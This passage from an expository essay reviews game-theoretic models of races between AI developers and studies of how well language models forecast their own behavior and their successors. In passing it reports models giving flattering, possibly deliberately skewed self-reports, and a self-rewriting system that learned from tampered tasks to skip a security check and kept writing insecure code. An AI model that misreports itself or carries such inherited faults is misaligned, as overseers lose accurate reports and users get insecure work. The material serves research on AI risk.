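If *x* is one half, this is 0 for every value of *y*. So a player who tosses a fair coin averages 0 against any opponent, even a far more intelligent one that has read its program, as long as the opponent can't see how the coin lands. In 1928 von Neumann proved that in every finite game between two players with directly opposed interests, each player has a mixed strategy of this kind, which secures the highest average payoff that the player can guarantee.

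Tossing a coin guarantees the matcher an average of 0, but it gives up possible gains against a weak opponent. If the mismatcher plays heads 80% of the time, a matcher who has noticed can average 0.6 per round by always playing heads. A cautious matcher can compromise by playing heads 60% of the time, which earns 0.12 per round on average if the forecast is right and loses at most 0.2 on average if the opponent faked the pattern to mislead the matcher.

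The guarantee can also give both players less than they could get by cooperating, as in the original research game. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found a more worrying case in a model of two AI firms. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

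A firm that starts level with its rival can secure a certain payoff by racing at full speed, whatever the rival does. The rival can't overtake it, so the firm knows exactly how much risk it will face and doesn't need a forecast. In one of the paper's examples, with profits measured relative to their starting level, racing secures about 0.345. If both firms keep pace with safety research, each gets 0.4, but neither can reach that by slowing down alone, since the rival might keep racing. Both outcomes are equilibria at this level of risk. At lower levels, no equilibrium of the simplest kind has both firms keeping pace with safety research forever. At higher levels, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

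### When knowing more about a rival raises the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presented the first model of AI competition that casts doubt on the natural assumption that A's company would plan better if it knew more about its rivals. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. Its system works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

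A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures *enmity*. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, which are 1.5 and 1.2, and *e* is 1. The weaker team could abandon all precautions and score 1.2, so the stronger team has to cut its safety to 0.3 to be sure of staying ahead, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If *e* is 0.5, the stronger team can keep its safety at 0.6. The weaker team would then have to cut its own safety to 0.3 to win. That 30% chance of success is worth no more to it than a 60% chance that its rival succeeds, because it values the rival's success half as much as its own. In general, the leader's safety is the gap in capability divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

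Armstrong and his co-authors compared this with two cases in which teams know less. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Risk is lowest in each row under complete ignorance, when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a strong team that learns its rival is close behind. Without this information, teams have less to gain from taking risks. Knowing everyone's capability can be more or less dangerous than knowing only one's own, depending on the numbers. More competitors usually increase the risk. With five teams instead of two, the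 first row's risk under complete ignorance rises from 0% to 60%.

The model assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck. With *k* for capability minus safety, state 1 beats state 2 with probability

*e*<sup>*mk*<sub>1</sub></sup> / (*e*<sup>*mk*<sub>1</sub></sup> + *e*<sup>*mk*<sub>2</sub></sup>),

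where *e* is now the mathematical constant and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 wins 60% of the time if *m* is 2 and 98% of the time if *m* is 20.

Public information about capabilities can raise or lower the risk. A state that learns its rival's capability may find that the two are far apart, which gives it little reason to cut corners, or that they are close, so that even a little more speed matters. The second effect dominates only when small leads are decisive. In an example plotted by Emery-Xu and colleagues, public information is riskier than private information when *m* is above 6 and safer when it is below. Ignorance of all capabilities, including one's own, is still never riskier than private information. They also found that the risk grows if the loser's system can cause a disaster too, since each side then benefits less from its own precautions.

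Their historical cases show both effects. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built them as fast as it could. By 1961, when it learned the truth, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information would probably have slowed the build-up. By contrast, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the Americans learned that a close rival had reached orbit first, and President Eisenhower sped up a satellite programme he had treated as a low priority. These cases illustrate the theory but hardly test it, because the number of missiles a country builds is a poor measure of how many corners it cuts.

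Laggards may also not behave as the model predicts, in which case a wide gap might not reduce the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe option. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an earlier theoretical paper, the laggard's behavior depends on its hostility. A moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and his co-authors report that in this line of work a wider gap increases the risk when enmity is high and reduces it when enmity is low. A therefore can't judge how B will react to its lead without knowing how much B would mind losing.

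Uncertainty about the technology may make governments less likely to race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), governments choose between a complete pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. A front-runner that knows exactly what building superintelligence requires may be confident enough to race. If nobody knows, neither side can be sure of winning, so even a selfish government may prefer to pause.

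### When rivals can respond

In the models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu, each team chooses its level of safety once. A team can learn whom it has to beat, but it cannot slow down when it sees a rival do so. Several models from 2026 allow teams to respond in this way, and in those models secrecy is often the greater danger.

In one version of their model of two firms, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a product. If both firms have been keeping pace with safety research, and each will race if it catches the other racing, a firm that cheats can build a lead that grows until it is detected. With a constant disaster rate of 0.9 per unit of time in the earlier example, their formulas imply that restraint can last only if detection takes less than about 0.6 units. A race at that rate would last about 1.1 units on average before a disaster. Fudenberg and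 Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, working inside the companies, could shorten the delay.

A can therefore plan around mutual restraint without needing to predict B's research, as long as A knows that each side would quickly find out if the other cheated, and would respond.

Faster news isn't always better, though, if the firms doubt each other's rationality. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study firms that can stop developing only once and for good. Each learns that the other has stopped after a random delay, and each thinks that the other may be a type that never stops. In one of their examples, a race ends in disaster after one unit of time on average. If the firms give each other only about an 8% chance of being rational, the results depend on the average delay:

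- If it is longer than about 2.3 units, an outcome in which rational firms both stop at once is stable, though so is a race to disaster.
- If it is between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- If it is shorter than about 0.6 units, a rational firm gains by stopping first, because a rational rival will soon see that and stop too.

In the middle range, news arrives fast enough to tempt each firm to keep going until it sees the other stop, but too slowly to make stopping first worthwhile. An agreement that improves monitoring only a little could therefore do harm. Even 8% is enough for some cooperation here because a firm that stops in time keeps its profits forever, and the example discounts later profits only lightly.

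*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers labs that tell rivals their findings as well as how advanced they are. In its main example, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule limiting every lab's research spending to the level best for the labs jointly would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. If every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and they would all slow to the same 69-month pace without a rule.

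Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of competition so that racing labs would move at that speed. The model is therefore not evidence that real labs are racing that hard. Its comparisons are more informative. If one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partway, so a planner can't count on its own restraint to change the race. Gan also notes that real open releases come late, leave out some research and reach foreign competitors.

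Rivals may also disagree about who would build the safer system. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a resulting "Saviour's Trap", in which a developer that believes its own system would be safer has an extra reason to finish first. If A's company and B's each believe this about their own system, better information about each other's progress won't slow either of them.

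### Where planning does break down

A plan can leave later acts open only if A doesn't have to commit resources to particular acts now. Suppose the January version will need specialised chips that take two years to make, and the right design depends on a discovery nobody has made yet. A then has to bet on what will be discovered, and Popper's argument applies in full. General-purpose chips avoid this bet if they exist and don't cost more than the flexibility is worth.

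Handing over a choice also stops making sense when A has little evidence about its successor's goals and a bad outcome would do great harm. Competition makes this situation more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability, and that methods for evaluating risk are much less useful if developers don't hold back when the results are bad. In the delegation example, a race brings the handover forward and leaves A less time to estimate *q*. A may have to choose between trusting a successor it hasn't been able to check and letting B's company get ahead.

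Planning around a rival is hardest when the payoff depends on coordination and no one arrangement stands out. A can still secure something by racing or tossing a coin, but that may be much less than both sides could have had by coordinating. Public commitments and quick, reliable monitoring help, but A can't set up monitoring of B by itself.

*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other. If A's company holds back a large reserve of computing power so that the January version can choose freely, B's company sees only a competitor that could suddenly speed up. The stakes are higher between states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that analysts since Thucydides have counted uneven growth and the resulting shifts of power among the causes of war. It adds that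 an AI race would leave each side unsure which is stronger and afraid of being overtaken. A state in that position may act before its rival's next system arrives because it can't predict what that system will be able to do.

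## How well do present AI systems predict themselves and one another?

A's ability to plan around its later self, the January version and B depends partly on how well a system like A can forecast them. Researchers have begun to test this with language models, but their experiments measure several separate abilities: predicting the model's own answer to a prompt, its success at a task, its behavior after more training, and another model's choices. A model that is good at one of these can be poor at another.

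### Predicting one's own answer

In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether a language model has information about itself that an outsider couldn't learn by watching it. They trained one model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical prompts. They then used records of that model's behavior to train a second model to make the same predictions about it. The first model was more accurate, and Binder's team concluded that it had privileged access to such information.

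Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, repeated this kind of training on four newer models, with about 30,000 examples. Typical questions were what the second word of an answer would be, or whether the model would pick one of the first options in a list. All four improved on kinds of behavior that the training had left out:

| Model | Correct before training | Correct after training | Always guessing the commonest answer |
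|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% | 73.6% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% | 70.2% | 42.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% | 64.7% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% | 71.4% | 38.4% |

So the skill is real and easy to train. But these figures don't include a second model trained to predict the first, so they neither support nor weaken the claim of privileged access.

That claim is now in doubt. A model could work out its answer silently and then read off the second word, which requires no insight into how it produces answers. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that Binder's team raised this possibility themselves. It also reports that a very simple statistical predictor did as well as the model in the tests it studied. The predictor used only the numbers that represent the prompt's words before the model processes them, so success in those tests doesn't require access to the model's later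 processing.

Another possible explanation is that a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. Song and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to judge sentences, for example whether they were grammatical, and compared the judgements with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than this resemblance would lead one to expect. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), by Jack Lindsey, accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, but attributes this to the concepts a model has learned and not to any awareness of its own processing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews both sides and calls the evidence mixed.

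Why A's forecast of itself is accurate hardly matters for A's own planning, but it matters a great deal in dealing with B. If A predicts itself well only because it resembles itself, a rival with a sufficiently similar model could predict A almost as well.

Some evidence does favour self-knowledge. *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to make choices that gave each feature of the options a random weight. In a separate conversation, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature. The models' reports correlated with the real weights at 0.54 and 0.50, while guesses by models without this training had correlations close to zero. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have inferred them from what people usually prefer. But the training may have stored a fact about the model's preferences, which the model then recalled like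 any other fact.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports a similar by-product of ordinary training. After Qwen3-8B had learned to begin its answers to 500 questions with arbitrary words, it could also predict its first word when asked, although its training had not included that task.

A model can also contain information about its coming answer without reporting it. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained simple predictors on a model's internal representation of a prompt. These often predicted whether the model would decline to answer or ignore the requested format, though they did worse when the output was long. The title is a little misleading, since the trained predictors made the forecasts, not the model.

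### From one answer to a habit

A planner usually needs to know how A behaves across many situations, rather than how it answers a single prompt. To decide on the data line, for example, A has to know how often it abandons slow projects. Blandfort and Pawar tested nine models on this kind of self-knowledge using nine behavioral evaluations, and ran three of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. In one evaluation, a user disputes a model's correct answers to exam questions, and the researchers record how often the model backs down in each subject. They then ask the model to predict those rates.

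They scored the predictions by correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship:

| Information given | Who makes the prediction | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| A description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's past behavior | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
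| The model's past behavior | Claude Sonnet 4, as an outside analyst | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, about themselves | 0.35 |

The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error, so asking about "you" instead of AI agents in general did not detectably change accuracy. The other models' average behavior, used without asking any questions, predicted a model's behavior at 0.53. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models mostly describe how AI assistants tend to behave. However, when a model saw the exact questions, its predictions about itself contained a little information that the other models' behavior did not (a partial correlation of 0.12). That could be self-knowledge or just a better reading of the questions.

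Asking models about themselves instead of a generic agent changed their answers only where a high rate would be harmful. In those cases, models that saw only a description put their own rate 15 percentage points lower than the generic agent's. Larger models were no more accurate about themselves than smaller ones, though a small improvement is within the margin of error. The study can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

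The training that worked so well for single answers had almost no effect here, raising the correlation for Llama's self-reports only from 0.18 to 0.19. For its mid-December forecast, A would therefore do better to consult its record than to rely on its own description of itself, and it might do better still to have another system read the record.

### Predicting success before trying

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. They switched off step-by-step reasoning because a reasoning model could solve the task while making its forecast. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail. More capable models weren't generally better at this, though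 they were within the Claude family.

The same researchers then offered each model nine contracts in a row, paying $1 for a solved task and charging $1 for a failed one. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that predicted its own successes perfectly would average 50 cents per offer. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 also saw its failures but kept accepting, and roughly broke even. The models' decisions were reasonable given their estimates of their chances of success, so the losses came mainly from those estimates being too high.

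AI systems predict themselves less accurately on longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 difficult software tasks. Before each attempt, an agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read the code but not run it. The "discrimination" columns below show the chance that a task the model solved received a higher estimate than one it failed, so random guessing would score 0.5.

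| Model | Tasks solved | Discrimination before the attempt | Discrimination after seeing the solution | Average estimate after seeing the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 61% |

Gemini's estimates before the attempt averaged 99%, so they were useless for choosing between tasks. Seeing the finished solution didn't improve any model's predictions, perhaps because plausible-looking patches raised their confidence estimates. With only 100 tasks, though, the differences between the two discrimination columns could be due to chance. Newer models have replaced all three, so the figures may not describe current systems.

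Training can remove much of the overconfidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained an agent on household tasks in a text-based world and compared its confidence at each step with whether the attempt eventually succeeded. The average gap between its confidence and its real success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much less able to tell a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. Similarly, A might learn that it drops 70% of its slow projects without being able to predict whether it will drop a particular one.

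### Predicting oneself after more training

Training a model to forecast itself can change its behavior. Blandfort and Pawar trained each of four models on records of its own tendency to say yes to different kinds of questions, then measured that tendency again. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated at 0.95 with its old behavior and 0.85 with its new behavior. Gemma's behavior hardly changed, and its predictions correlated at about 0.95 with both.

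Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem and say that a model trained this way partly describes the model it used to be. Their results for Qwen support this claim. It fits Llama less well, because Llama's predictions matched its new behavior (0.93) better than its old behavior (0.74), even though Llama changed the most.

In all of these cases the model describes itself after training, but A and Redwood's recursive forecasting both need a forecast made before it. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) presents a tool that estimates how training data will change a model without doing the training. In one test on Qwen2.5-32B, the tool predicted that an unintended behavior would appear 23.2% of the time, and after training it appeared 63.4% of the time. The tool correctly predicted the direction of the change, which simpler checks of the data had missed entirely, but greatly underestimated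 its size. Because the tool analyses the model from outside, even accurate predictions would not show whether the model can predict its own future behavior.

Forecasting a training run is the closest thing to forecasting a successor. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed 11 language models the first 20% of 682 real training runs, along with the settings, a description and some of the code, and asked them to predict the rest. A score of 0 means no better than repeating the last value, and 1 is a perfect forecast. On smooth curves of training error, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66, against 0.62 for the best curve-fitting program. On the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the best language model scored 0.43, against 0.13 for the best curve-fitting program in the main comparison. No method reliably spotted runs that would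 later fail.

In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues changed the training code in a way that took effect only after the visible part of the run. From a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly ranked all 36 pairs of runs that differed in this way. Picking whichever run was ahead at the time gave the correct ranking for 46% of the pairs. This is useful to A, which has to decide in mid-December whether a slow start is a bad sign. But a training-error curve can show that the January version is learning without showing which experiments it will be able to design.

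No published study appears to test directly how well a model forecasts its successor's abilities. The literature on self-improving systems, which Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, survey, is largely concerned with evaluating new versions once they exist. A direct test could work like this:

1. Before the January version finishes training, give A the training plan and the results of earlier versions.
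2. Ask A for probabilities of the successor's overall success rates, of its success on particular new tasks, and of particular changes in its behavior.
3. Keep the forecasts secret until the evaluation is over, so that neither the developers nor the successor can react to them.
4. Score them with a proper scoring rule against three alternatives: no change from A, a continuation of the trend, and the forecasts of another company's model that has read the same documents.

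A would be a useful forecaster if it beat the trend, but the test would suggest that A has special knowledge of its own line of models only if it also beat the other company's model. Vinge's principle implies that A might predict success rates well and still be unable to name the solutions its successor will find. The researchers would also have to repeat the test over many successors, perhaps small ones made for the purpose, because forecasts about any one successor tend to be right or wrong together.

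The behavioral questions should include inherited faults, which a forecast limited to test scores could miss. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment with a system that rewrites its own instructions. Tampered test tasks led it to add an instruction to skip a security check on web connections, and later versions kept writing insecure code even after further rounds on clean tasks.

### Predicting other models

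Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that models are fairly good proxies for one another. Each model's predictions about itself fitted the other models' behavior (0.25) almost as well as its own (0.27). Measuring several similar models may therefore be a better way to predict how a model will respond to a situation than asking the model itself. The method fails when models differ, though. In one evaluation of how often agents break the rules they are given during long tasks, the other models' average behavior had a correlation of −0.09 with the target's. A research plan is more like those long tasks than like an exam question.

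Being the same model doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. In the software experiment, the forecaster and the worker were copies of the same model with different instructions, and the forecasters were still badly overconfident. Before the attempts, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. If A and B share mistakes, A can't treat B's agreement as confirmation.

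*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) compares self-prediction with prediction by others more directly. A model writes a sentence at a low or high "temperature", the setting that controls how random its word choices are, and then judges which it was. Other models make the same judgement from the same prompt and sentence. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that the models had no advantage when judging themselves.

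In these experiments the target neither knows about the forecast nor gains by defeating it, so predicting the target is easier than the task A faces with B. To test forecasting between rivals, researchers could have two models play a game such as matching pennies for many rounds and record each model's forecast before every move. The win rate alone wouldn't be enough, because a pair of excellent players and a pair of careless ones could both split their wins evenly. Pairing a model sometimes with a copy of itself and sometimes with a different model would show whether similarity helps forecasting when both have a reason to be unpredictable.

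### Quasi-introspection and the proposed threshold

Zhang and colleagues review the evidence and find that models know their own abilities only partially, simulate their own behavior poorly, and detect their own errors unreliably. They also find that models' attempts to improve themselves are shallow and usually level off after a few rounds. They call this combination *quasi-introspection*, meaning approximate self-knowledge that works in some areas and not in others.

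That is a fair summary of the experiments, but it sets a very high standard. They define full introspection as a system's ability to simulate its own program for a limited number of steps. To do this, a language model would need an adequate description of its own parameters, which are far too numerous to fit in the text it can read at once. A model could fall well short of this standard and still predict its own behavior well, as Lloyd's wife predicted his lunch order.

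Zhang and colleagues also conjecture that an AI system could keep improving without human help once it can simulate itself well enough to find and correct its own faults. Below that threshold, self-improvement would stall or degrade. Their review does not establish this conjecture, which resembles the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that machines below a certain complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build more complex ones.

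They prove part of this for an idealised program. If a finite, self-contained program can deliberately change any part of itself, it must contain a description of itself and a means of reading that description. They acknowledge that this structure doesn't guarantee better performance. The proof also has little bearing on a system that gets help from outside. A can test the January version, use other programs and consult people, so it might help build a better successor without containing a full description of either. At one company, AI systems already do much of the work on their successors, under supervision and with only the patchy self-knowledge that the review describes. No experiment has compared systems above and below the proposed threshold.

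### Forecasting the world and forecasting oneself

AI systems have a much better record on elections, wars and markets. In July 2025, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* found that the leading models still trailed superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. That October, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* reported that the best models were well calibrated but had trouble choosing sources and using late news.

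By mid-2026 the best AI systems could forecast almost as well as top professionals. The blog Astral Codex Ten estimated from results on the forecasting site Metaculus that the best AI forecasters would score about 31 in July, against 36 for top professionals. In a recent Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, people took the first two places and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. The Hindustan Times reported in September that an AI had since won one of these Cups. Each Cup has only about 50 questions, so luck strongly affects who wins.

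AI systems appear far worse at forecasting scientific progress, which matters more to A. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses questions built from 4,760 advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. GPT-5.4 chose the right method from four options 79% of the time. It was right 49% of the time about whether an advance would happen by a given date, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%. It also dated the advances an average of 9.5 months too late.

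Both poor results should be discounted somewhat. The yes-or-no questions often require a model to tell a real finding from a slightly altered version, and GPT-5.4 scored only about 50% even on advances from before its training data ended. Since these questions are just as hard when the answer is already public, they don't measure foresight alone. The date results are biased too, because the questions cover only advances that happened. A sensible forecaster who allowed for the chance of a long delay would seem too pessimistic on these cases.

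Several differences make it unfair to compare the self-prediction results with the tournament results, which look better. The tournament leaders are the best of many entrants, and some use *scaffolds*, programs that guide a model through a long search. One such system read 212 sources to answer a single question about the common cold. Most of the self-prediction experiments gave ordinary models little more than a prompt. Questions about elections also come with polls, market prices and other people's forecasts, whereas nobody publishes odds on whether a particular model will fix a particular bug. The scores aren't comparable either, because a tournament ranks forecasters against one another, while the self-prediction studies report correlations and overconfidence.

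Blandfort and Pawar's design avoids most of these problems because it changes only whom the question is about and keeps the model, the information and the scoring the same. When the models saw the exact questions, they were about as accurate about themselves as about AI agents in general. The data therefore show that being the subject of the forecast gives present models little or no advantage and makes their answers more flattering, but not that forecasting oneself is harder than forecasting others.
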